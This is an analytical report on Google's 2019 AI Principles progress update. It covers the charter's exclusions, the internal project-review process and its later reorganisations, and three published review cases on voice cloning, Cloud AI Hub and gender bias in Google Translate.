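# Google's 2019 AI Principles Progress Update: the review process, the published cases and what outsiders could check

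## What Google promised in 2018 and reported in 2019

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a charter that set seven objectives for its work on artificial intelligence and listed four kinds of application it said it would not pursue. A year later Google published its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (the one-year report), its first annual account of how it was putting the charter into practice. The report runs to about twenty pages and covers staff training, research, the internal review of projects, and meetings with people outside the company. The charter's wording left a good deal open, so judging whether Google kept its promises first requires working out what it promised.

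### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven was a US Defense Department project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the deal, according to Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*. Google insisted that the work was "non-offensive", but Meyer pointed out that the technology could plausibly help to target people.

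In April, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, met with staff. According to unnamed sources cited by Meyer, Greene said that Google was drafting ethical principles, that it would take on no other work like Maven until it had them, and that she was sorry it had signed the Maven contract without them. The protest kept growing, and Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reported more than 4,000 signatures by June. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that dozens of employees resigned and that Google decided not to renew the contract.

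Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The seven objectives, in short form, are that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go to uses that fit the rest of the list. Few people would object to any of them. The four exclusions, which stood until Google rewrote the Principles in February 2025, are more specific:

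1. Technologies that do "overall harm", or probably will. If a project carries a material risk of harm, Google will go ahead only if it believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and it will add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
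4. Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Each of these exclusions has a qualifier that determines much of what it rules out. Because the first covers only "overall harm", a product that hurts some people is not excluded if a reviewer judges that it helps others a great deal more. This is nearly the same weighing of harms and benefits as in the first objective, where Google says it will proceed if the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks, so the first exclusion adds very little to that objective.

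The phrase "principal purpose" is also vague, and Kelleher noted that it is unclear which weapons it refers to. A defender of Maven could say that the project's principal purpose was to analyse video, while a critic could answer that analysing video from military drones directly facilitates injury. The text supports either reading, so the Principles do not clearly rule out the project that Google's employees had protested against. Google also did not promise to leave military work altogether. In the same announcement, it listed cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue as areas where it would continue such work.

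The third exclusion bans only surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms", which Google did not name. Kelleher complained that the United States was rewriting many such norms at the time, which makes them an unstable standard.

For everything that the exclusions do not catch, Google gave reviewers four factors to consider:

- the main purpose and likely use of a technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use
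- whether the technology is unique or generally available
- whether its use will have a significant impact
- whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom

These four factors are sensible, but Google attached no weights or thresholds to them, so two careful reviewers could apply them to the same project and reach different conclusions.

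Critics saw this at once. The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) described the policy as having "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, in its analysis *Google*, welcomed the Principles as a starting point but objected to the vague language, the ill-defined exclusions, and the lack of transparency and accountability in the process. Kelleher also relayed CNBC's observation that the promise to "work to limit" harmful applications was less explicit than earlier Google guidelines. Google reportedly replied that it could not control every use of its technology.

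That reply is partly persuasive. A flat ban on anything that could harm anyone would rule out web search and machine translation, and a two-page charter can't settle in advance what thousands of engineers will build. But this charter's wording leaves Google's reviewers to decide, case by case, what "overall harm" means, so evidence about their decisions matters more than anything else the company could report.

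### What the one-year report contains

The report is undated. Google announced it in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, and another site's copy of that post, *Responsible AI* (2019), is in that site's June 2019 archive, which establishes the month but not the day.

Google said the update was meant to point practitioners to its technical work and give general readers "a sense" of the breadth of its activity and of how it was putting the Principles into practice. It would be unfair to fault the update for not being an audit, but its modest aim affects what readers can learn from it. A box near the front gives a shortened version of the objectives and exclusions, leaving out the four factors for judging uses and the passage on continuing military work. The update does not mention Project Maven.

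The first of the main text's four parts covers education. More than 10,000 Google employees took training on unfair bias in machine learning, and more than 40,000 students completed a fairness module in the company's public Machine Learning Crash Course. A newer course, "Tech Ethics in Practice", began in the last quarter of 2018. Google modelled it on materials from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, and it includes the AI Principles, case studies and advice on where in the company to take a question. About 200 employees, including more than 50 senior leaders, had taken it in person at offices in Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Munich and Zurich. A version for leaders covered incentives and performance metrics, and some of the senior people who advise on the most difficult AI Principles decisions also took it.

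The second part, on technical work, is mostly a list of 79 research papers and 12 tools. One tool, the What-If Tool, shows how a model's results change when a user alters the inputs or imposes a fairness constraint. Another, TensorFlow Federated, is software for federated learning, which trains one shared model across many devices while each user's data stays on the device. One paper proposed model cards, a standard format for disclosing a model's results in fairness evaluations and the ethical considerations it raises.

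An appendix lists all of this, and the papers do come to 79 if counted generously. One was only "submitted for publication". *The Secret Sharer*, a study of how neural networks memorise private data, appears twice, with the same five authors but different subtitles. Several papers come from conferences in early 2018, before the Principles existed. The 12 "open-source tools" include a course module, a guidebook, a tutorial and a search engine for datasets. None of this is scandalous, and the research is real, but the totals are the kind a company gets by asking every team for anything that might belong on the list.

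In the third part, on internal processes, Google says a responsible innovation team handles the daily work of reviewing projects, with senior experts above it and senior executives above them. Google says it reviewed "hundreds" of AI-related projects during the year. This part also contains three example reviews, although Google promises only two in the overview and includes two in the companion post. The third concerns gender bias in Google Translate, which the overview lists under technical progress, so someone may have moved it late and forgotten to correct the number.

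The last part covers outreach. Google took part in more than 100 workshops, conferences, panels and closed-door meetings, and met "thousands" of stakeholders (more than 4,000, according to the companion post). It had held confidential roundtables in ten countries to get comments on early versions of the Principles. It chose 20 projects from 2,602 applications to share $25 million in grants for work on social and environmental problems. One paragraph discusses the external advisory council that Google had announced and abandoned that spring.

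### Counting activity and showing results

A count of activity measures what people did, such as writing papers, taking courses or attending meetings. Evidence of a result shows that the activity changed something. For the AI Principles, a result would be a project that Google changed, delayed or refused, or a product that it improved for its users. The main figures in the one-year report fall into these two categories as follows.

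| Figure | What it counts | What a result would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 79 research papers | Publications | A product that Google changed because of a paper |
| 12 tools | Releases | A fault that a team found and fixed with a tool |
| Over 10,000 employees in training on unfair bias | Attendance | Trained teams catching more problems before launch |
| About 200 employees in tech ethics courses in person | Attendance | Projects that those employees questioned or altered |
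| Over 100 outside events | Meetings | Advice that Google took, and what it did with it |
| "Hundreds" of projects reviewed | Reviews | How many projects went ahead, changed or stopped |

Every figure in the table counts activity. The report's only evidence of results is in the prose of its three examples. For instance, Google Translate now shows users both a feminine and a masculine translation for some words, which anyone who used the website could confirm. Google picked these few results, and the report gives no numbers to show how typical they are.

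The last row of the table matters most. The "hundreds" of reviews Google reported in June 2019 could mean 200 or 900, and, more importantly, Google does not say how they came out. Its December 2018 update reported fewer reviews, just over 100, but also said that Google had modified some of the work and held back a small number of products. Those quantities are rough too, but they give some information about outcomes.

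A total number of reviews, without their outcomes, doesn't show whether the process stopped many projects or none. A breakdown of outcomes would have helped, but it would have left some questions open. If Google had approved 95 per cent of the projects it reviewed, the reviewers might have been lenient, or the training might have led teams to drop their bad ideas before review. Readers would need to know the reasons for the refusals as well as their number, and a company has ordinary commercial grounds for not discussing products it decided not to launch.

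The activity counts, if accurate, show that Google put effort into training and reviews. Doing neither would have been damning. Reporting activity is reasonable after only one year, because training has to happen before it can have any effect. But a company could produce the same counts whether or not the Principles ever led it to give up a product.

The plans for the following year are similar. Google said that it would expand its educational work, increase the diversity of its teams, build on its research and tools, pilot new processes, explore other forums for outside engagement, and keep sharing what it learned. Almost none of these plans has a number or a deadline, so it is hard to see how Google could have failed to meet them. Google made two firmer commitments. It promised quarterly updates to its Responsible AI Practices, a public set of technical recommendations. It also planned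 a four-module video version of the tech ethics course for all employees, and wanted thousands of them to take it by the end of 2019.

Google seems to have trained roughly that many people, though it is unclear whether it did so by that date. In July 2020 Google reported that 5,000 employees in its cloud business had taken a version of its ethics training, which it had made mandatory for teams that deal with customers. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) puts the number of employees trained on the Principles at over 10,000. Both figures again measure attendance. Google has continued to publish annual reports, as it noted in *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 post about that year's edition. The latest is its *Progress Report* (2026), published that February.

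## How a project was reviewed and who decided

Google first described its review process in December 2018, in its six-month update on the Principles, and again in the one-year report. The 2020 progress report and an undated one-page sheet, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, describe it more fully. Google must have written the sheet after the one-year report, because it links to Fairness Indicators, testing tools that Google launched in late 2019. These later accounts can't reliably fill gaps in the early ones, because Google kept revising the process and a step it first described in 2020 may not have existed in mid-2019.

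### The steps of a review

In two early accounts, Google did not explain how its reviewers found out about projects. In December 2018 it said only that it assessed "new projects, products and deals", and in the one-year report it said that its responsible innovation team assessed projects "with particular relevance to AI". By 2020, according to Google's report for that year, any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Reviewers also searched the pipeline of upcoming research and customer deals for risky projects. This search matters because a team that is keen to launch something has little reason to request a review.

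The reviewers then analyse the likely benefits and harms. In 2018 they considered the "scale, severity, and likelihood" of the best and worst outcomes for each product or deal. In the one-year report, Google added that it assessed each project against all the Principles, so a product with excellent privacy protections could still fail because of bias. Google did not say how a reviewer should compare, for example, a probable small benefit to a million people with a possible severe harm to a hundred.

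In its two early accounts, Google mentions senior specialists from across Alphabet, its parent company, as a source of expert advice, but it mentions no role for outsiders in reviewing individual projects. In the process sheet, Google says that reviewers consult colleagues on privacy, security and fairness and, "if necessary", trusted advisers outside the company. In the 2020 report, it adds that reviewers asked Google's staff networks for the views of groups underrepresented in the technology industry.

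Mitigation means changing a project to make it less risky. In 2018, for example, Google modified its research on visual speech recognition (software that reads lips) to "clearly outline" how the technology could assist people and what its limits were. That sounds more like a change to the description than to the software. By 2020, reviewers and project teams were working out changes together over several rounds. Leaders approved the agreed changes, which then became part of the product's development plan.

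It is hard to tell from Google's accounts who made the decision in an ordinary case. In 2018 Google said that the responsible innovation team made "initial assessments" but did not say who made the final ones. In the one-year report, it said the senior experts had authority over launches. In the process sheet, the reviewers decide whether to pursue a project, and in the 2020 report the central team "assesses how to proceed". Google may have changed the arrangement, or it may have described the same one loosely.

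The accounts agree much more closely on escalation. In all four, senior executives take the hardest cases, particularly those that affect several products. Only the 2020 report states explicitly that the executives could significantly change or stop a project.

Finally, a decision can become a precedent. "Establishing precedents" was already one of the responsible innovation team's duties in the one-year report, and by 2020 the team kept a library of case studies, which it revisited as new solutions appeared. Google compares this to case law in the process sheet. Unlike courts, which generally publish their reasons and let the losing side appeal, Google kept its library internal, and none of its accounts of the process includes an appeal.

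### The three groups and the ATRC

By mid-2019 Google had described three groups, with these powers:

- **Responsible innovation team:** ran daily operations, assessed projects and developed standards. Its members, some of them part-time, included social scientists, ethicists, engineers, lawyers and human rights specialists.
- **Senior experts:** gave advice case by case and had "authority to make product or technology launch decisions".
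- **Senior executives:** reviewed "complex and challenging issues" and helped to set policies for several products at once.

The experts' authority over launches first appears in the one-year report. An expert with that authority can enforce a refusal, but may also be responsible for the business that wants to launch the product.

Google said the least about the executives, who are the most powerful group. In December 2018 it called them a "council", and it did not respond when Business Insider asked for the names of the executives in the review groups. In the one-year report, Google called them only "senior Google executives".

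The name Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) comes from the press. On 6 April 2019, two days after Google ended its outside advisory council, Bloomberg published an article by Brustein and Bergen, which also ran in The Star as *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019). The main difference between the two bodies was that the ATRC had actual power, while the outside council could only have given advice and never met.

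A September 2021 Reuters story, which Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control*, described the ATRC as a company-wide ethics panel of "over a dozen top executives and engineers". The ATRC is almost certainly the council Google mentioned in 2018, although Google does not use that name in any of its four accounts.

Reuters also reported that in 2020 the ATRC held back new services that read people's emotions. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the responsible innovation team, said one reason was that cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so software that infers emotions could be insensitive. The following year, a Google Cloud committee put under review an older service, released in 2015, that sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The ruling therefore did serve as a precedent, though slowly, since the older service had already been available for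 about five years when the ATRC ruled.

### Refusals at Google Cloud

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, had two review committees of its own. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, explained the division of labour. Iced Tea examined general building blocks that many customers might use, and Lemonaid examined custom systems that a particular customer wanted. (Andrew Moore, a senior Cloud executive, thought that both names were acronyms but that everyone had forgotten what they stood for.)

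One proposed building block was software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Moore worried that managers could use the same software to obstruct a union, or that a repressive government could use it to track dissidents, and told Kahn that Google had been wary of developing it. Moore also said that Google turned down a custom project to judge how stressed callers to a support line were from their breathing and tone of voice, because it thought the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too high.

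Reuters gave a more detailed account of another refusal. In September 2020 a financial company suggested that AI could assess people's creditworthiness better than existing methods. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. The Lemonaid committee, which had about 20 members, voted unanimously against the project in October, reasoning that a system trained on past lending data could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. It then barred all deals related to creditworthiness until someone resolved the problem.

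This is good evidence that Google's reviewers could reject a project when money was at stake. The story relies heavily on interviews with Google's ethics managers, and Google did not name the client. Still, it includes a month, a vote and wording from a policy the committee circulated to staff, far more detail than Google gave in the one-year report. Lemonaid also told the sales team that Cloud hoped to build credit products someday, so the decision was an indefinite postponement.

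The refusal came more than a year after the one-year report, so it isn't evidence of how often reviewers refused projects in the period the report covers. The best evidence of refusals in that period is still the few product uses that Google had held back by December 2018, including a general-purpose facial recognition service.

### How Dragonfly escaped review

Reviewers could reject only the projects that reached them. Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China, raised perhaps the most obvious human rights questions of any Google project in 2018. When Google announced the review process in December 2018, a spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Dragonfly was not among the first 100 or so projects reviewed by then. Google did not immediately answer questions about why.

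There are some innocent explanations. Dragonfly was under way before the new process began, and Google may have classed it as a search product rather than an AI project. But the fourth exclusion in the Principles concerned human rights, and the process has a serious gap if it skips a search engine designed to censor because of how the company classifies it. Dragonfly's executives also reportedly circumvented the company's normal procedures and shut out legal and security staff. If those reports are right, the project might have escaped almost any internal review.

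Under Google's later rules, an employee who knew about Dragonfly could have requested a review in 2020, and a pipeline check might have found the project. But both safeguards fail if executives keep a project secret from the employees who would object and the reviewers who run the check.

### Rules, independence and names

Google designed its review process to rely on judgement, saying it had made the Principles "intentionally high-level" so that they could adapt to new technology and circumstances. This argument is reasonable, because few people in 2018 could have written a sensible rule for every use of emotion recognition, and looking at real proposals is a good way to learn what the problems are.

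Outsiders can't check a judgement without seeing the reasoning. A single sale would prove that Google had broken a promise never to sell credit-scoring software, but almost any decision is compatible with a promise to weigh benefits against harms. Precedents could solve much of this problem by turning particular judgements into rules, as Lemonaid did with credit scoring. Google would have had to publish them for outsiders to benefit.

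Employees also make useful reviewers because they can see confidential work early and negotiate changes while a product is still easy to change. But rights activists told Reuters that a company's ethics committee cannot be truly independent. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said transparent, independent committees might be the best solution, but thought them unrealistic and favoured external oversight. The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible enough to allow innovation.

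Outside review can also fail. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a study of how such boards could reduce risks, cites the resistance to some members of Google's outside council. Its other example is Axon, a supplier of police technology, whose ethics board effectively ended in June 2022 after three years. A company that can dissolve its outside board has not given up much control, so outside reviewers would need some protection from dismissal, as well as access to the projects.

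The case for keeping members' names secret is weaker. Anonymity may protect reviewers from harassment or from lobbying by colleagues, which is a decent reason not to name junior staff. It's much less persuasive for top executives, who are already public figures. Without their names, nobody outside can tell whether the person judging a product also runs the division that would profit from it. Some of Google's investors later complained about this lack of disclosure.

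### What became of the process and the Principles

In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google (2022) announced that it had expanded the responsible innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. The stated reason was "more centralized governance" across all product areas. The team also adopted a new framework that defines risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. So a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 1,000 counts the same as a harm of size 1 that is certain to happen. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of *not* launching a product, such as a diagnostic tool that could have helped patients.

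Google said that most reviews ended in approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions, but gave no percentage. Some projects went through several reviews. LaMDA, a language model for conversation, had eleven.

The reviewers were also working out what the surveillance exclusion meant. With help from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility, Google concluded that acceptable surveillance technology must at least satisfy legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Under its draft guidelines, reviewers would consider the technology's purpose, then its users, then the safeguards it needed. This was an improvement on the 2018 principles, which left "internationally accepted norms" undefined.

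On 4 February 2025, Google removed all four exclusions from the Principles. It argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC called the new commitments imprecise and said Google should honour its earlier promises. The new text still mentions human rights, but it no longer lists anything Google will refuse to build. Reviewers could still advise against a weapon or a surveillance system but could no longer cite a ban.

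Military work had prompted the Principles, and Google later returned to it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reported that on 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named Google among eight companies with agreements for the use of AI on classified networks. Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, but very few people outside the government could check how the military used the technology on a classified network.

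*Why I Left Google DeepMind* is a critical account by Alex Turner, who opposed the deal from inside Google's main AI laboratory. Turner lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed a framework that, by Turner's account, nobody evaluated. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, insisted that the Principles "haven't changed". That may be true of the months before the deal, but it is plainly false of the period since 2018. Turner answers the argument that Google should "work with Western democracies" and "beat China" by saying that it could do so without giving in to every demand from President Trump. Turner lost this internal dispute, but the removal of the exclusions can be confirmed without relying on Turner's account.

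Google reorganised its reviewers again that summer. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis announced changes at DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email about moving DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarised that report. The team of about 90 tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, were doing. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported concern that the team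 would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google's argument for the 2022 move, that a central team can cover every product, could also support this one. But this move puts the team in a lobbying department, whose job is to persuade governments of the company's case, rather than a compliance office, whose job is to stop the company from breaking rules. If the team finds a serious danger in a new Gemini model, it will now work alongside people with good reason to want that finding kept quiet.

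## The cases Google chose to describe

Google keeps its library of precedents internal, so in 2019 outsiders had to rely on the three examples in the one-year report to learn how its reviewers reasoned. The examples concern a research paper on copying voices, a repository of machine learning components (Cloud AI Hub), and gender bias in Google Translate. The voice paper is the most useful example because Google's reviewers made a factual claim about it that anyone can check against the paper's results.

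### The text-to-speech paper

A Google research group wrote a paper on text-to-speech software that could learn a new voice from very little audio. Google expected the technology to help people who have trouble speaking because of ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles, or after a tracheotomy. It feared that someone could use it to imitate a particular person, either to deceive others or to get past a voice-activated security system. The reviewers also asked whether voices of certain ages, accents or genders would be easier to copy, but Google does not report what they concluded.

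They decided that the technology had "limited potential for misuse", mainly because it needed high-quality recordings rather than "arbitrary recordings from the internet", and because listeners could tell the generated voices from the real ones. Google therefore published the paper, but said that it did not plan to release the models, or the code for building such models from arbitrary data, "due to the risk of overall harm".

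Withholding the code because of overall harm seems consistent with calling the potential for misuse limited, since a working program helps everybody, not just the experts who could build one from a paper. Strangely, Google's companion blog post doesn't mention that the code was withheld, although this is the most reassuring part of the case.

#### How the system copies a voice

*Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (Chen, Assael and colleagues, 2018) builds on WaveNet, a neural network that generates speech one tiny sound sample at a time, predicting each from those before it. WaveNet normally needed hours of recordings from each speaker. The researchers divided the model into a large core shared by all speakers and a list of 200 numbers for each speaker that captures what is distinctive about their voice. They trained both parts on about 800 hours of speech from more than 2,300 people.

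They then tried three ways to copy a new voice. The simplest leaves the core unchanged and searches for the 200 numbers that make the new person's recordings most probable under the model. Because it sets so few numbers, it can work with seconds of audio. The most successful method starts with those numbers and then adjusts the whole network, holding back a tenth of the recordings to detect when the model starts memorising the rest. The last uses a separate network to predict the numbers from a recording, which takes almost no computation but gave the worst copies.

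#### Could listeners tell?

The researchers tested the system on people whose voices were not in its training data: 39 readers from LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobooks, and 21 American speakers from VCTK, a less noisy set of recordings. Listeners rated how natural each clip sounded. In a separate test, they heard a real clip and another clip of the same person, either real or generated, and rated how similar the voices were. The researchers also ran the clips through speaker-verification software, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker.

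These are the results for the most successful method, with up to five minutes of audio from each audiobook reader and up to ten from each VCTK speaker:

| Measure | Audiobooks, real | Audiobooks, generated | VCTK, real | VCTK, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 4.38 | 4.13 | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| Similarity (out of 5) | 4.30 | 3.75 | 4.59 | 3.97 |
| Verification error rate | 2.47% | 1.85% | 2.79% | 4.33% |

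The similarity scores partly support Google's claim. Chen and colleagues wrote that the gap between real and generated clips "suggests" that humans can still tell the difference. But they never asked listeners to identify the generated clips, and a lower average rating does not show how often listeners could do so. The generated VCTK voices also averaged 3.97 on a scale where 4 meant "very similar".

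The test was also easier for listeners than a real fraud would be, because each listener had a genuine clip to compare with. Someone who gets a call from a supposed relative hears one voice, over a phone line, and isn't expecting to grade it. Google's reviewers stated the paper's tentative inference about listeners' abilities as fact.

The software results are worse for Google's case. The table gives the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. For the audiobook readers, the software made fewer errors with generated clips than with the readers' own recordings. The researchers suggested that the copies may be close to the average of a person's voice, while real speech varies more.

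They then gave the software the harder job of separating real clips of a person from generated clips of the same person. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.56 for the VCTK voices. This software recognises speakers, and a detector designed for synthetic speech might have done much better. But banks that identify customers by voice also rely on speaker recognition, and fooling such systems was one of the harms Google said it was worried about. Google did not mention this result when it explained its decision.

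Its argument about the quality of recordings is better. Chen and colleagues used clean audio and described copying voices from noisy recordings as an unsolved problem. They hadn't tested arbitrary recordings from the internet, so the reviewers' claim was a reasonable guess. The need for clean audio also protects some people much more than others. Anyone who narrates audiobooks, hosts a podcast or gives speeches has probably published several minutes of it. Listeners rated copies made from just ten seconds of an audiobook reader's speech 3.41 for similarity, between "moderately" and "very" similar.

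Google could have made a stronger argument for publication by pointing out that the technology was not unique, a factor reviewers were supposed to consider under the AI Principles. The researchers compared their system with several others from 2018 that could copy a voice from limited audio, including one that needed only five seconds. Suppressing the paper would have kept little from a determined fraudster, who could have read about the other systems.

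Anyone can read the paper, study its scores and listen to samples on a public web page. The paper ends with a warning that systems needing less data increase the potential for harmful uses, and a call for research on detecting misuse. Google used similar language in the one-year report, so the review may have prompted that passage, though Google does not say so. Withholding the code made copying harder but not impossible, because the paper describes the method in detail and the audiobook recordings are public. However, about 300 hours of the training speech belonged to Google.

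#### The company-wide policy and later voice cloning

In its 2020 report, Google disclosed that several reviews of text-to-speech projects had gone up to its council of senior executives. The council set a company-wide policy that included not open-sourcing text-to-speech models, because people could put them to "nefarious use". According to Google, the policy affected its commercial speech service and Google Lens, its visual search tool. Google did not say whether the 2018 paper was among the cases that reached the council.

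A precedent had become a rule, as with Lemonaid's ban on credit scoring. Outsiders can check part of this rule, because open-sourcing a model makes it public.

The judgement about "limited potential for misuse" has held up less well. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) called this kind of adaptation, also known as voice cloning, a "hot research topic" and listed systems that needed no transcripts of the target's speech. In *AdaSpeech*, a paper from Microsoft, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2021) adapted a model to new voices with 20 sentences per voice, or about a minute of speech. They designed it to cope with recordings made in very different conditions from the training data, which weakened the barrier Google had relied on.

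By 2025, cheap consumer services could clone a voice from a short clip, and criminals were using cloned voices to impersonate relatives and public officials. Google's reviewers reached a defensible conclusion about the one system they were judging in 2018, but it would have been badly wrong within a few years as a forecast for the technology.

### Cloud AI Hub

Cloud AI Hub was a website where companies could find and share ready-made machine learning components, such as trained models and data pipelines. The expected benefit was that businesses could reuse components instead of building their own. But Google expected outside organisations to publish much of the content, and it could not easily check all of that against the Principles. A contributor might upload a model that others could use to cause harm, or might describe one misleadingly.

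During the review, the product team came up with several safeguards. It designed the site so that users would help curate the models, including for unfair bias, planned a reputation system to show which contributors had expertise, and offered guidance on inclusive machine learning. Google also issued terms of service for the site, promised to remove problematic content and said it would add fairness tools as they became available.

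Google concluded that these safeguards made it "more likely" that the content would be useful and well maintained, and went ahead with the launch. This is a low bar, since almost any safeguard makes a good outcome more likely. Google did not indicate how much risk remained.

The timing further weakens the case. BigDATAwire's *Google Ups its AI Game* (2018) reported the site's announcement on 8 November 2018. According to Google Cloud's launch post, the first test version gave customers components made by Google's own teams and a private area for sharing within their organisations. A beta version followed in April 2019, as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. Two months later, in the one-year report, Google still listed a public community and marketplace among its future plans.

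Community curation can't do much until the site has a public community. The limited launch was probably a better safeguard than most of those Google described, because it kept strangers' uploads off the site while the company worked out how to handle them. For the same reason, the launch did not seriously test Google's plans for handling those uploads.

Customers could see the product, but the promises are harder to check. The one-year report contains no example of content that Google removed or rejected. In its October 2019 service-specific terms, Google Cloud (2019) included clauses on translation and celebrity recognition in the AI section but none on AI Hub, though it may have put AI Hub's terms of service elsewhere.

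Google seems to have discontinued AI Hub without announcing it. Google added new sharing tools to AI Hub in September 2019, but the AI section of Google Cloud's (2021) summary of services, updated that April, did not include it. This is weak evidence, because the summary may have left out beta products. AI Hub is also missing from a separate Google Cloud list of shutdown dates for many old AI services, which includes the April 2025 shutdown of the legacy AI Platform's training and prediction services. Under the 2019 terms, Google could discontinue a beta product at any time without telling customers first, so it may never have had to announce a date.

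The product no longer exists, but the problem the reviewers were trying to solve remains, because Google still distributes other organisations' models. In April 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Model Garden, its current catalogue of models, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*.

### Gender in Google Translate

Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google Translate used to give only one translation, and it had learned from existing translations on the web to make doctors male and nurses female. Google responded by showing both versions.

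Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explained how the new system handled a Turkish phrase:

1. **Detection.** A classifier decides whether the phrase is gender-neutral. Searching for "o" is not enough, because Turkish speakers can leave the pronoun out: "Biliyor mu?" can mean either "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples that people had labelled.
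2. **Translation.** If the phrase is neutral, the system asks the translation model for a feminine version, a masculine version and a default version. A marker at the start of the request tells the model which gender to use.
3. **Checking.** The system confirms that the feminine version is feminine, that the masculine version is masculine and that nothing else differs between them. If one version has "really" where the other has "actually", the user sees only the default translation.

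For "o bir doktor", the two English sentences differ only in "he" and "she", so the user sees both.

Johnson reported that the model could reliably produce both genders 99 per cent of the time, but that figure covers only the second step. The final check was so strict that users got both translations for only about 60 per cent of the phrases that should have had them. Johnson also estimated that about 10 per cent of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about six in every hundred Turkish queries produced both translations, and another four should have but did not. Google included none of these figures in the one-year report.

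The feature at first covered only single words, such as "surgeon", for translations from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Google had not yet addressed non-binary gender but said it was exploring it.

The system improved considerably after the one-year report. In April 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) announced a different method. The new system translates the phrase once, checks whether the translation has added a gender that the original lacked, and if so rewrites the sentence in the other gender. It then checks that only the gender has changed. Google no longer had to build a separate detector for every language, and it extended the feature to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian.

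Google measured the reduction in bias by how much less often the system assigned a gender that the original had not specified. If an old system did so 90 per cent of the time and a new one 45 per cent, the reduction would be 50 per cent. For Turkish to English, the reduction rose from 60 per cent under the first method to 95 per cent under the second. When the system showed two translations, it was right to do so 97 per cent of the time.

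These percentages are Google's own measurements, but users could see the change itself. Fortune (2018) reported on 7 December 2018 that the feature was available, six months before Google presented it as an example of its review process. In presenting it, Google reused much of the wording of its original announcement.

The Translate case shows little about how Google reviews projects. Translate had been running for years, and Google was choosing whether to fix a known fault. Google describes no argument for stopping the project, no harm that the new feature might cause and no condition that reviewers imposed. The case is decent evidence that Google put engineering effort into reducing bias, but a company with no review process could have made the same fix.

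### The decisions missing from the one-year report

Google had given more revealing examples in its December 2018 update. The most important was a general-purpose facial recognition service, which other companies could have built into their own software. Google put it on hold until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", but it did not list the questions or set a date for answering them.

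Outsiders could at least confirm that Google wasn't offering the product. In its 2020 report, Google said that customers in a range of industries had asked for its facial recognition technology, which it had never made generally available, so the hold probably cost it some sales.

The hold did not apply to every use of facial recognition. Google later sold a tool that recognised celebrities to vetted media companies, after an outside human rights assessment. It also included a facial recognition feature, Face Match, in the Nest Hub Max, a home device with a camera. Face Match was off by default, and after setup it compared faces on the device without sending images to Google. These decisions are reasonably consistent, because Google could restrict who used the celebrity tool and how Face Match worked, whereas almost anyone could end up using a general-purpose service.

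The other example from December 2018 was the lip-reading research that Google had modified to set out its benefits and limits. Google did not identify the research, so outsiders could not compare versions from before and after the review. The closing passage of the text-to-speech paper may be a similar amendment. If so, it warned readers fairly but did not change what the technology could do.

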